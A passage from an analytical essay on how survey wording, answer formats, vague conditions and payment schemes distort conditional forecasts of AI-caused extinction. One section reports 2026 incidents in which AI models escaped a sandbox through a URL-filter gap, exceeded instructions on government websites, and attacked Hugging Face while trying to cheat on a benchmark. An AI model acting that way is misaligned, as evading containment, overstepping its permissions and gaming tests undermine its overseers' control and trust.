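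The preference for round numbers makes the gap look larger than it is, because few people choose anything between 5% and 10%. If 49% of respondents answer 10% or more and the rest answer 5% or less, the median is 5%, but it rises to 10% if 51% answer 10% or more. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The 51% must belong to the wording about control, since no other wording had a median of 10%, and a handful of different answers would have lowered that median to 5%.

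Still, the results went in the same direction in two rounds, which is hard to attribute to chance and fits the effect of unpacking. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complains that it invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The wording about control does supply a mechanism, though a vague one.

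In a conditional survey, the effect of this difference in wording could be mistaken for an effect of c. If researchers took P(U) from the broad wording and P(U|c) from the narrow one, these medians would give a relative risk of 2 even for a condition with no bearing on extinction. That is higher than most of the superforecasters' answers in *Conditional Trees*. The description of U has to be identical in both questions, even if c itself concerns a loss of control.

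### Percentages and odds

The answer format can affect responses more than the size of the event does. Desvousges and colleagues asked some people whether they would pay $1,000 towards oil-spill protection, and 34% said yes. Of the people who named their own amount, only 3% chose $1,000 or more.

Probabilities of extinction can shift by far more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated and debated the chances of global disasters. It also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

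| Median probability by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, as 1 in X, with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' estimate of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and their estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000. They can't have been expressing one stable probability in two ways.

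The percentages may have been wrong and the odds right, since people overestimate small quantities. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) discusses a YouGov poll about what share of the population various groups make up, and calls it "entirely predictable" that respondents would massively overestimate the share who are transgender. A respondent who thinks of percentages as whole numbers from 0 to 100 also has few ways to say "possible but extremely unlikely".

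But the examples in the follow-up are anchors too. Most people don't know how to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, and examples such as lightning and the presidency suggest where an unlikely event belongs. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president will enter a number above 10 million, and both medians were just above 10 million.

The lower figures are also hard to believe. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than human activity at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The graduates' figure of 1 in 15 million covers every cause, including nuclear war and AI, yet it is more than 600 times lower.

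The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change lowered the answers. An experiment could test them separately by asking some people for percentages, with the lightning example written as 0.0003%, and others for 1-in-X odds, with only common events as examples, such as rolling a five with a die.

Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, come closest to this. In three experiments, people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, even when people saw the probabilities of other risks for comparison. These comparisons did not reduce the effect of scale, but they did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and they changed estimates of more common events less. The format and the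 examples therefore probably both contributed to the fall in the graduates' estimates, although these experiments did not concern extinction.

Studies of how people *read* risks make the result more puzzling. Pighin and colleagues (2023) conclude from earlier work that a risk tends to seem higher as "1 in X" than as a percentage or as a number out of a larger total. In one study they describe, people were less willing to take a holiday in a country where "1 in 3811" people had COVID-19 than in one where "26 out of 100,000" did, almost exactly the same rate. This can be reconciled with the graduates' answers, because if 1 in 1,000 feels more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to express only slight concern has to choose a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format. But the effect on readers seems far too small to explain a factor of 600,000.

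Some people may also misunderstand the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can take 1 in 700 for a greater chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes that mistake and wants to report a high risk will type a large X, which the researcher will record as a tiny probability. People have difficulty translating small numbers even when they aren't forecasting. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson had people convert proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots, and found several kinds of bias.

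AI Impacts argues that the graduates' results probably don't undermine its own survey. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had thought little about them. This is a good defence of the AI researchers' median of 5%, but it would be a weaker defence of the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, where the difference between a small number and a minuscule one could matter a great deal.

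The format also affects which conditional answers are coherent. If an event has a 4% chance and a graduate puts AI extinction at 2%, the highest coherent P(U|c) is 50%. If the same graduate's P(U) is 1 in 30 million, the maximum is 1 in 1.2 million, and nearly any answer that sounds like a warning exceeds it. Researchers must at least use the same format for both questions. A forecaster who gave P(U) as 1 in 30 million and then P(U|c) as 2% would have a relative risk of 600,000, most of which might come from the change of format.

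### Relative risk on a whole-percent scale

Some surveys don't allow very small nonzero answers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reproduces a question about the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two". Respondents answered on a slider that started at 0 and moved in steps of 1%, so the smallest nonzero answer they could give was 1%.

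Suppose a forecaster believes that c would raise the probability of extinction from 0.01% to 0.2%. The relative risk is 20, which would make c an excellent warning sign. The value recorded on the slider depends on how the forecaster rounds.

| | P(U) | P(U given c) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's beliefs | 0.01% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Both rounded to the nearest percent | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
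| Both rounded up, because U is not impossible | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Only P(U given c) rounded up | 0% | 1% | Infinite |

None of the recorded results is close to 20. Dropping the respondents whose P(U) is zero makes the calculation possible again, but it removes the sceptics, whose answers are essential in a survey meant to find out what would change their minds.

Rounding also distorts answers that look usable. A recorded 1% could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and a recorded 3% for anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so a rise from 1% to 3% could represent a relative risk anywhere from 1.7 to 7. The same rounding barely changes the relative risk for a pessimist who goes from 20% to 60%.

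AI Impacts says it would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers in its survey stood for tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. That is true of an unconditional survey, but in a conditional survey errors in these answers matter most, because relative risk divides by P(U).

A scale with more decimal places lets forecasters record smaller probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that response scales with finer distinctions can improve the accuracy of forecasts about geopolitical events. But forecasters can check the outcomes of most such events within a few years, and the result does not show that anyone can make fine distinctions among probabilities below one in a thousand.

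*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's plans, raises the question of whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. One participant suspects that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they so rarely think about events that unlikely. If so, a forecaster who believes c would raise the probability of extinction from 0.000001% to 0.001% might write 0.001% both times. The survey would then record a relative risk of 1 instead of 1,000, however many decimal places it allowed.

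## Vaguely specified conditioning events

Two respondents can read the same condition and imagine different events, and a finer scale does not fix this. The wording of c may not settle whether a given incident counts, or it may cover incidents that have little in common. It may omit circumstances such as how governments responded. It may also leave unclear whether respondents should treat c as a discovery about the world or as a change that someone makes to it. All of these faults appear in *Conditional Trees*, although its question writers worked hard on their criteria.

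### From an expert's idea to a question

The events that experts named in their interviews were often too vague to forecast. One expert's scenario for 2050 included an economy that was "getting crazy". Another would have worried more if, by 2040, the world had not responded to powerful AI by "adequately ramping up appropriate regulation". Two people could disagree in 2040 about whether that had happened, so it would not work as a warning sign.

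Operationalisation means turning such a description into a question with criteria for deciding whether the event happened. McCaslin and colleagues never completed this step for either of these two ideas. For some others, they relied on a named judge. One question uses Joe Carlsmith's definition of "strategically-aware" AI and resolves positively if he says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. This gives a definite answer, but respondents must forecast Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology.

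The question about frozen accounts and lost votes, titled "Administrative disempowerment warning shot", shows how much an expert's idea can change when it is turned into a forecasting question. The expert had described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their lives in some important administrative domain, for example by putting them on a watchlist. The lockout causes significant harm, and the response is insufficient, such as a "crappy workaround" or "security theater". In the finished question, any one of five events by 2030 counts as the warning shot.

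| AI systems keep people from | How many people | For how long | Comparison given to respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their money | 1% of a country's population (or assets worth 0.5% of GDP) | A year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Voting | 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One national election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony |
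| Travelling | Over 3% of residents | Three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| The internet, or parts of it | Over 10% of the population | Three months | None |
| Some types or areas of housing or work | Over 5% of citizens | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

These thresholds are far easier to check than "significant harm", but some vagueness remains. Most of the clauses require that AI systems be "responsible" for the restriction. If software flags a passport and an official then revokes it, two careful judges could disagree about whether the software or the official was responsible.

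### Mild and severe cases

The mildest events that meet these criteria are quite ordinary. If each of the 800,000 frozen British accounts belonged to a different person, the freeze affected about 1.2% of the country's population. A fraud-detection system that froze as many accounts for a year would satisfy the condition. Arguably, so would AI age checks that kept everyone under 18 off some legal websites for three months, because children make up more than a tenth of the population almost everywhere. At the other extreme, an AI system might throw out a twentieth of the votes in a national election against the wishes of the people running it.

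A coherent respondent averages over all the events that would count as c, weighting each by its probability given c. Mild events are usually more common than severe ones, so the right answer is often close to the probability of catastrophe given an event that only just qualifies. But the words "disempowerment" and "warning shot" in the title suggest a much more severe event.

Suppose two respondents, Ana and Ben, both give a severe lockout a 1% chance. Both put the probability of extinction at 20% after a severe lockout and 0.8% after a mild lockout or no lockout. Their P(U) is therefore the same, 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.8%, or about 1%. They disagree only about how often banks and websites will use AI in ways that happen to meet the thresholds.

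| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe lockout | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of only a mild lockout | 19% | 1% |
| P(c) | 20% | 2% |
| Severe share of qualifying events | 5% | 50% |
| P(U given c) | 1.8% | 10.4% |
| Relative risk | 1.8 | 10.5 |

Ana and Ben disagree only about what banks and websites usually do, but a researcher who saw only these answers would think they disagreed about whether lockouts are a sign of extinction. Learning whether c happened would remove about 6% of Ben's uncertainty about U but only 1% of Ana's, on McCaslin and colleagues' measure.

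Some respondents may not average as Ana and Ben did. A respondent with Ana's beliefs who counted every kind of lockout for P(c), but pictured only the severe kind for P(U|c), would answer 20% to both. If their P(U) is 1%, P(U|c) can be at most 5%, so the survey software would reject the answers. Some of the incoherence in *Conditional Trees* could have come from respondents changing the event they had in mind between answers.

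The real answers to this question look a little like Ana's and Ben's. The superforecaster who would have raised P(U) a hundredfold gave the event a 0.5% chance, whereas the other seven gave it 18% on average and would hardly have changed their P(U). Among the experts, the respondent who stood out gave it 5% and would have tripled their P(U), while the group's averages were a 37% chance and a relative risk of 1.9. In both groups, someone who thought the event unlikely also thought it unusually alarming. These two respondents could have pictured only severe cases, but they could equally have pictured the same event as everyone else and disagreed about how likely and how alarming it was.

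Forecasters who imagine different mixtures of scenarios can even disagree about whether an event raises or lowers the risk. The question "No aligned AGI" resolves positively if, by 2070, no AI system has broad, advanced abilities and also appears to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its designers intended. That could happen because AI research had stalled or because companies had built extremely capable systems that nobody could control. The superforecasters' average relative risk was 0.8 and the experts' was 1.5. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the condition as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind. This was the experts' most informative question, scoring 14.7% of the maximum, so it matters whether the two groups were imagining the same future. Splitting it into "no AGI" and "AGI, but not aligned" would show whether they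 disagree about either one.

### What precise criteria can lose

Tighter criteria make an event less vague but can remove whatever made it informative. McCaslin and colleagues' question writers tried to keep as much of each expert's idea as they could while making the question resolvable. They also adjusted thresholds or removed elements when an event would otherwise have been nearly certain or nearly impossible, since such events have little value of information. Either aim could explain why they dropped the insufficient response from the lockout question. But the expert may have worried most about that response, because it would show that institutions could not cope with a visible failure.

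In another case, an expert described a major AI disaster that led the United States, China, Israel and others to coordinate very closely on alignment. The finished question omits the disaster and asks whether an intergovernmental organisation for AI standards will exist by 2050, with the United States and China as members, a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understand existential risk. Respondents therefore consider the reassuring cooperation without the alarming disaster, and may well lower their P(U) where the expert would have raised it.

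A question due to resolve in 2026 started from the idea of AI systems helping to develop other AI systems. It resolves positively if at least two of three things happen: reputable journals publish three review articles written solely by AI, three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use, or over 70% of leading mechanical engineering researchers say they could not do their current work without AI. All three could happen without AI contributing anything to AI research. AI could also transform AI research while journals refused to publish review articles written by AI.

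Question writers can sometimes replace a vague element with a measurable one. One expert was worried about harmful AI incidents that nobody had good ideas for preventing and that few politicians cared about. The question writers required an incident that kills at least 200 people or does at least $2 billion of damage, followed by another such incident at least two years later. The second incident is only crude evidence that the response to the first failed, but anyone can check whether it happened.

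Rewording also makes the interview answers hard to compare with the survey answers. The interviewees gave their conditional probabilities for loose ideas, before the writers turned those ideas into questions. If an expert said that a lockout would double their P(U), but survey respondents barely changed theirs, the expert and the respondents may disagree about AI, or they may have answered about different events.

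### Background that respondents have to fill in

A question can have clear criteria for an event but leave its timing, its cause, and the response to it unspecified. The lockout question does not specify the cause. A government might order an AI system to blacklist its opponents, a bank might install faulty software, or an AI system might act against its operators' instructions. The first would mainly be evidence about the government, and only the last would be direct evidence that AI is hard to control. Respondents can average over these causes, as they can over mild and severe lockouts, but it is easier to assume one without noticing.

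The question about AI killing over a million people includes more of the background. The people nominally in control must not have intended the deaths. Within two years, a panel of experts must also judge that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar incident in the following three years by less than 10%, so respondents don't have to guess whether governments acted. But the added detail makes the event less likely, and the superforecasters gave it an average chance of only 6%. The question also requires the panel to estimate a small change in the probability of a very rare event, which is about as hard as the forecasts themselves.

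### The OpenAI pause of September 2026

The "power-seeking behavior warning shot" question began as an expert's idea about conflicts that cause people to shut down an AI system. The final question resolves positively if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy their own AI system after it displays at least one of several behaviours. These include taking control of a bank account, hacking, and getting around its developers' attempts to curtail its activities. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. A summary in the same paper mentions only "an AI (costing >$5M)", which a hurried reader could take as the cost of disabling the system.

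On 20 September 2026, a model OpenAI was training got onto the internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have live access, but it found a gap in the filtering of web addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and tested its security. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that training had restarted.

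| What the question requires | What happened | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own AI system | OpenAI was training the model | Yes |
| At least $5 million to develop | It was apparently among OpenAI's most capable models | Almost certainly |
| A listed behaviour | It got around a block on internet access | Yes, on the natural reading |
| An attempt to disable or destroy it | OpenAI stopped the training run | Unclear |

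The criteria do not settle the case because they do not define "disable". Stopping a training run stops the model from doing anything, and the question sets no minimum duration. But OpenAI was repairing its network and always intended to resume training. This is very different from the conflict the expert described, so "no" seems closer to the original idea, though "yes" is a defensible reading of the text.

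It is also unclear which system's behaviour led to the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. If those incidents prompted the pause, the systems that misbehaved may not be the ones OpenAI paused.

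An earlier pause has similar problems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two separate reasons for concern: a cyberattack by its models on the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. The question's list includes hacking but not a test of a different model's abilities. The question also requires only that the developers act *after* the behaviour, whereas the expert wanted the behaviour to *cause* the shutdown.

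The superforecasters' average relative risk for this condition was 2.4. If a judge ruled that the September pause met the condition, probably few of them would feel obliged to more than double their probability of extinction, and they could reasonably say that they had imagined something worse.

### Two other conditions

The "deceptive AI warning shot" is even less clear. Its summary describes a costly incident, but one of its three alternative criteria requires only that a top lab publicly report "deceptive" behaviour by an advanced system, or something equivalent. A report on a harmless laboratory test could be enough. Experts gave the event a 66% chance and a relative risk of 1.1, while superforecasters gave it 32% and 3.2. Perhaps the experts imagined test reports and the superforecasters imagined costly incidents. But an event that a forecaster considers 66% likely can't multiply their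 P(U) by more than about 1.5, and this limit may explain much of the difference in relative risk.

It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as this event. Transformer calls it a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, but points out that it did not happen in a test of whether the models would deceive anyone. According to TechRadar, the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark, which is arguably equivalent to deception. Another of the question's alternative conditions is met if an official analysis finds that a system "may have acted" deceptively. The question counts passive concealment as deception, so almost any unauthorised hack could qualify.

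TechRadar also quotes OpenAI as admitting that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The alternative about public reports therefore partly measures how open labs are. A lab could prevent the event by being secretive, without making its systems any safer, and a respondent might take a candid report as mildly good news.

By contrast, the criteria for the intergovernmental organisation are clear enough to apply. Condon reports that in September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. That agreement does not create an organisation with a budget and the job of verifying standards, so the condition is not yet met.

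### News or intervention

Respondents who agree on what the event c is may still differ in whether they treat it as evidence about the world or as an intervention, where someone brings c about and everything else starts out the same. This can change whether c raises or lowers their forecast. For example, if governments are more likely to pass a safety law when AI looks dangerous, learning that the law passed can raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, even if introducing the law would reduce it.

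Suppose AI is hard to control in 100 of 1,000 possible futures and easy to control in the other 900. Catastrophe can happen only where AI is hard to control, and the risk there is 20% without the law and 10% with it.

| | Law passes | Law does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 60 futures, 6 catastrophes | 40 futures, 8 catastrophes |
| AI is easy to control | 90 futures, 0 catastrophes | 810 futures, 0 catastrophes |
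| All | 150 futures, 6 catastrophes (4%) | 850 futures, 8 catastrophes (0.9%) |

With 14 catastrophes in total, P(U) is 1.4%. Learning that the law has passed almost triples the forecast, to 4%, because the law is a sign that AI is hard to control. But the law itself halves the risk. There would be 20 catastrophes (2%) if someone blocked it in all 1,000 futures, and 10 (1%) if someone imposed it in all of them.

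P(U|c) is the 4%, the right number for anyone looking for warning signs. A legislator deciding how to vote should compare the 1% with the 2%, and would be seriously mistaken to conclude from the 4% that the law was dangerous. Market prices for bets on what will happen under a policy can mislead in a similar way, because they also reflect the circumstances in which a government would adopt it. If some survey respondents answer 4% and others 1% because they read the question differently, the average of their answers doesn't estimate either probability.

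McCaslin and colleagues accepted events that would not themselves cause extinction, which was sensible for finding warning signs. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the most informative events for each group was a change in their own peers' views about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because such a change would mean surprising new information had come to light. Bribing the peers to announce a new opinion would bring about the event as worded but would not change the risk.

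### Better wording and what it costs

The easiest improvement is to tell respondents which reading to use. This can take about 20 words, as in "Suppose you learn in January 2031 that this happened, and consider what else it would tell you about the world." To measure the effect of a policy, the wording could instead be "Suppose a government does this for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is."

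Adding borderline examples also takes little effort. McCaslin and colleagues' question writers already had to think of cases that would meet the criteria without matching the expert's idea, and cases that would match the idea without meeting the criteria, so they could show respondents one of each. For the power-seeking question, they might add that a pause to repair the testing environment doesn't count unless the system stays off for six months. That sentence would have settled the September case, although writing it in 2023 would have taken some foresight. Nobody can predict every borderline case, so a question with a distant deadline also needs someone with the authority to rule on the unforeseen ones.

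Describing a typical case ensures that everyone pictures the same event, but it imposes the researchers' view of which events are typical. Ana and Ben could no longer express their disagreement about banks. The detail may also make the event more persuasive, as in the forecasts about Poland. Researchers would learn more by asking for the chance that a qualifying event would be severe, then for P(U) given a severe event and given a mild one. This requires three answers instead of one, which adds 26 answers to a survey of thirteen conditions. If that is too many, researchers can ask respondents which clause they thought likeliest to be met. This would show whether two people had answered about the same thing, though it wouldn't correct their answers.

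The background to a hypothetical event is the hardest part to specify fully. Three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the harm was deliberate, whether it happened before 2028 and whether governments responded well, produce eight versions of every condition. A more practical approach is to state the one fact that would change forecasters' answers most and let them average over the rest.

All of this gives respondents more to read. The expert's description of the lockout took about 40 words, and the finished question takes nearly 400. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading it would take longer than the one minute that superforecasters had for each question in the screening round. McCaslin and colleagues treated the mental load on forecasters as one of their criteria for a good question, and they suspect that complex questions attract fewer volunteers. In August 2024 they posted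 four of their most informative questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website where visitors are not paid to spend 20 minutes on a question's details.

Respondents who don't read the full criteria will answer based on the title. It would therefore help to put a short, accurate description of the most common qualifying event at the top, with the full criteria below it for settling disputes. For the lockout question, that description might be "AI systems wrongly freeze the bank accounts of one person in a hundred for a year", which sounds much less like the beginning of human extinction than "administrative disempowerment" does.

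## Whether respondents have reason to answer sincerely

A respondent can read every clause of the lockout question, settle on 16.8%, and then type a different number. Underinference, anchoring and misreading affect what a forecaster believes, whereas an insincere forecaster reports something other than their belief or doesn't make the effort to form one. Clearer wording doesn't remove the temptation to do this. A reward for honesty might, but it is hard to design one when the hypothetical event probably won't happen and nobody would survive the catastrophe to settle the forecast.

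### Reasons to report a different number

Some respondents want to influence policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) predict in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that people who think a catastrophe is imminent will be the most willing to overstate its probability, and will insist that they believe the inflated figure. They offer no data on this, but the motive is plausible. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, someone who believes the probability is 0.5% may feel justified in saying 2%.

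In a conditional survey, a respondent who exaggerates P(U) can make a warning sign they care about look weaker. Suppose a forecaster's P(U) is 5% and c has a likelihood ratio of 20, which makes P(U|c) 51% and the relative risk about 10. If they report a P(U) of 20% to alarm the reader but answer the conditional question honestly, the relative risk drops to 2.6. Someone who wants governments to act as soon as c happens instead has an incentive to keep P(U) modest and exaggerate P(U|c).

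Other respondents care about how they look. A sceptic can report a rise in probability they don't believe in to seem open-minded, and an expert who wants to seem consistent can repeat an estimate they have already published. Respondents also have a reason to copy P(U) into the next box, because that takes less effort than working out a second estimate.

### What a called-off bet pays for honesty

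The first section described a ticket on U given c, which pays $100 if both events happen and refunds the buyer if c doesn't. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti took bets of this kind as the meaning of a conditional probability. In the version that Pfeifer and Sanfilippo set out, stating that P(U|c) is x means being willing to pay s × x for a ticket worth s, for any s. The buyer's gain is

gain = s × c × (U − x)

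where c and U equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When c is 0 the gain is zero, so the bet is off. A negative s turns the buyer into the seller, which means that a forecaster can expect to lose money by naming a price that is either too high or too low. This definition also works when P(c) is zero, where dividing by P(c) would be impossible.

A proper scoring rule gives the same incentive without a second party. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports r scores 1 − (1 − r)² if U happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If their true probability is p, reporting r lowers their expected score by (p − r)², so honesty is best. For a conditional forecast, the rule applies only if c happens, and otherwise the forecaster gets a fixed amount:

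expected loss from misreporting = P(c) × (p − r)²

In the running example, P(c) is 4% and the forecaster believes 16.8%. Reporting 6% instead lowers the expected score by 0.04 × 0.108², or about 0.0005 of the maximum. If a perfect score pays $100, that is five cents. Exaggerating to 50% costs 44 cents, probably too little to deter a committed campaigner. If 20 minutes of thought would move an answer from 6% to 16.8%, the forecaster earns about 15 cents an hour for the effort.

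In theory a larger prize solves this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that honesty remains the best policy when verification is unlikely but possible, because multiplying every payment by a constant doesn't change which report earns most. A prize of $2,500 for an event with a 4% chance would raise the cost of saying 6% to $1.17, the same as a $100 prize if c were certain. But this holds only for people who care about average winnings and not risk, and $1.17 would still be little pay for 20 minutes of work. The choice of rule also matters. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) shows that all proper rules reward an honest report, but some reward the work of refining a belief more than others.

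### A catastrophe that nobody can pay for

These sums assume that somebody will eventually pay out on U. Even if c happens by 2030, the answer about U may not arrive until 2100, when most of today's respondents will be dead. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to send the money or receive it. Payment is then possible only in futures without the catastrophe, where the quadratic rule pays 1 − r². The expected payment is

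(1 − p) × (1 − r²)

which is highest when r is zero, whatever p is (short of 100%). Once c has happened, a forecaster who believes 16.8% expects $80.85 for saying so and $83.20 for saying 0%. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that asks someone how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and pays them when the quarter ends. That person should also say zero.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a logarithmic rule for existential risks because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities and gives a score of minus infinity to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. But nobody could impose that penalty after an extinction, so forecasters would still score best by reporting 0%.

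The forecaster could be paid up front for a promise to pay $100 in 2101 if humanity survives. The likelier they think extinction is, the less they should charge, so the lowest price they would accept reveals their P(U). But raising P(U) from 0% to 1% lowers that price by only 1%, as does raising the annual interest rate from 3% to 3.014% over the 74 years. The buyer would also have to trust the forecaster's heirs to pay.

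### What *Conditional Trees* paid for

None of the payments that McCaslin and colleagues describe depended on whether an answer was honest or accurate. Respondents to the main survey received a fixed sum for completing it. A superforecaster who followed the instructions spent more than four hours on the thirteen questions, but would have earned the same sum by spending a minute on each. The fixed sum did at least give respondents no financial reason to prefer one number to another.

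The interviewees, by contrast, would each receive $1,000 if a question derived from their interview was among the project's "highest value" questions. The interviewers were short of time and did not explain further. McCaslin and colleagues later judged the questions by how much other people expected to learn from them. An interviewee who guessed this had reason to name events that would alarm the judges, even if other events would do more to change the interviewee's own mind. One who wrongly guessed that the prize depended on their own numbers had reason to exaggerate P(U|c). Few interviewees can have known which guess was right, so the prize probably encouraged careful thought about events more than it distorted the probabilities.

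The superforecasters also predicted the experts' answers. The researchers had those answers by the end of the study, so they could have rewarded accuracy on this task almost immediately instead of waiting until 2100.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose basing payment on this kind of prediction. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median answer. People whose predictions are closer earn more. The payment doesn't depend on c or U, so the organisers can pay without waiting to see whether a 4% condition occurs or the world ends.

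Their mathematical model shows why this could produce honest answers. Each forecaster works to obtain a private estimate of the truth, which is noisy but right on average. Since everyone else's estimates are also right on average, a forecaster's own estimate is their best guess of both the truth and what the others will say. A bigger prize makes it worth working harder for a more precise estimate. The model assumes that forecasters start with no view about the answer, are unbiased, and expect the others to report honestly.

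Even then, honesty is only one of the stable outcomes. In the same paper's example, three people each win a prize if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The low-effort outcomes stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and that hard work would lead them all to the same figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hoped-for result as a Schelling point, an answer that people reach without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

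Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about outcomes less than a month away, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win $100 bonuses for coming closest to what happened, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, bonuses went to people drawn at random.

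| Median result | Scored against the outcome | Scored against superforecasters | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of best guess (lower is better) | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Error of the full range of estimates (lower is better) | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
| Minutes spent | 41 | 44 | 37 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average. Rewarding respondents for predicting superforecasters' answers worked as well as rewarding them for predicting reality for best guesses, and slightly worse for the full range. Both worked better than offering no reward for accuracy.

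This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that they would report sincere beliefs about extinction. The method is meant to have participants predict each other's answers, but Lehmann notes that these participants predicted the answers of a panel they could reasonably expect to know more than they did. Someone who thinks the panel is nearly always right has no reason to distinguish what is true from what the panel will say, whereas members of two equally expert groups that disagree about AI have good reason to distinguish what is true from what the other group will say.

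Suppose a forecaster believes that P(U|c) is 16.8% but expects the other group's median to be 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, with a quadratic payment out of $100, answering honestly costs them $2.19 compared with answering 2%. Understating their belief in the called-off bet cost them only five cents, so the incentive to hide it under reciprocal scoring is over 40 times as large as the bet's incentive to report it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest recruiting only people with strong records, since nobody should expect such people to be biased. This is weak reassurance for extinction, because no one has a record of forecasting it.

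Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But an AI expert may have a private reason for worry that is harder to share, such as years of experience with how a particular lab makes decisions.

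In a second study, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters used reciprocal scoring in August 2020 to predict American deaths from COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Their median forecast with no new policy was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and about 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

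Karger and colleagues also asked the participants anonymously whether they had been sincere. Of the 19 who answered, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. A difference of that size would turn 16.8% into 14% or 19%, which is small compared with the other errors in a conditional survey. But these participants were forecasting deaths in an epidemic, for which they shared published models, rather than a probability on which their colleagues differed a hundredfold.

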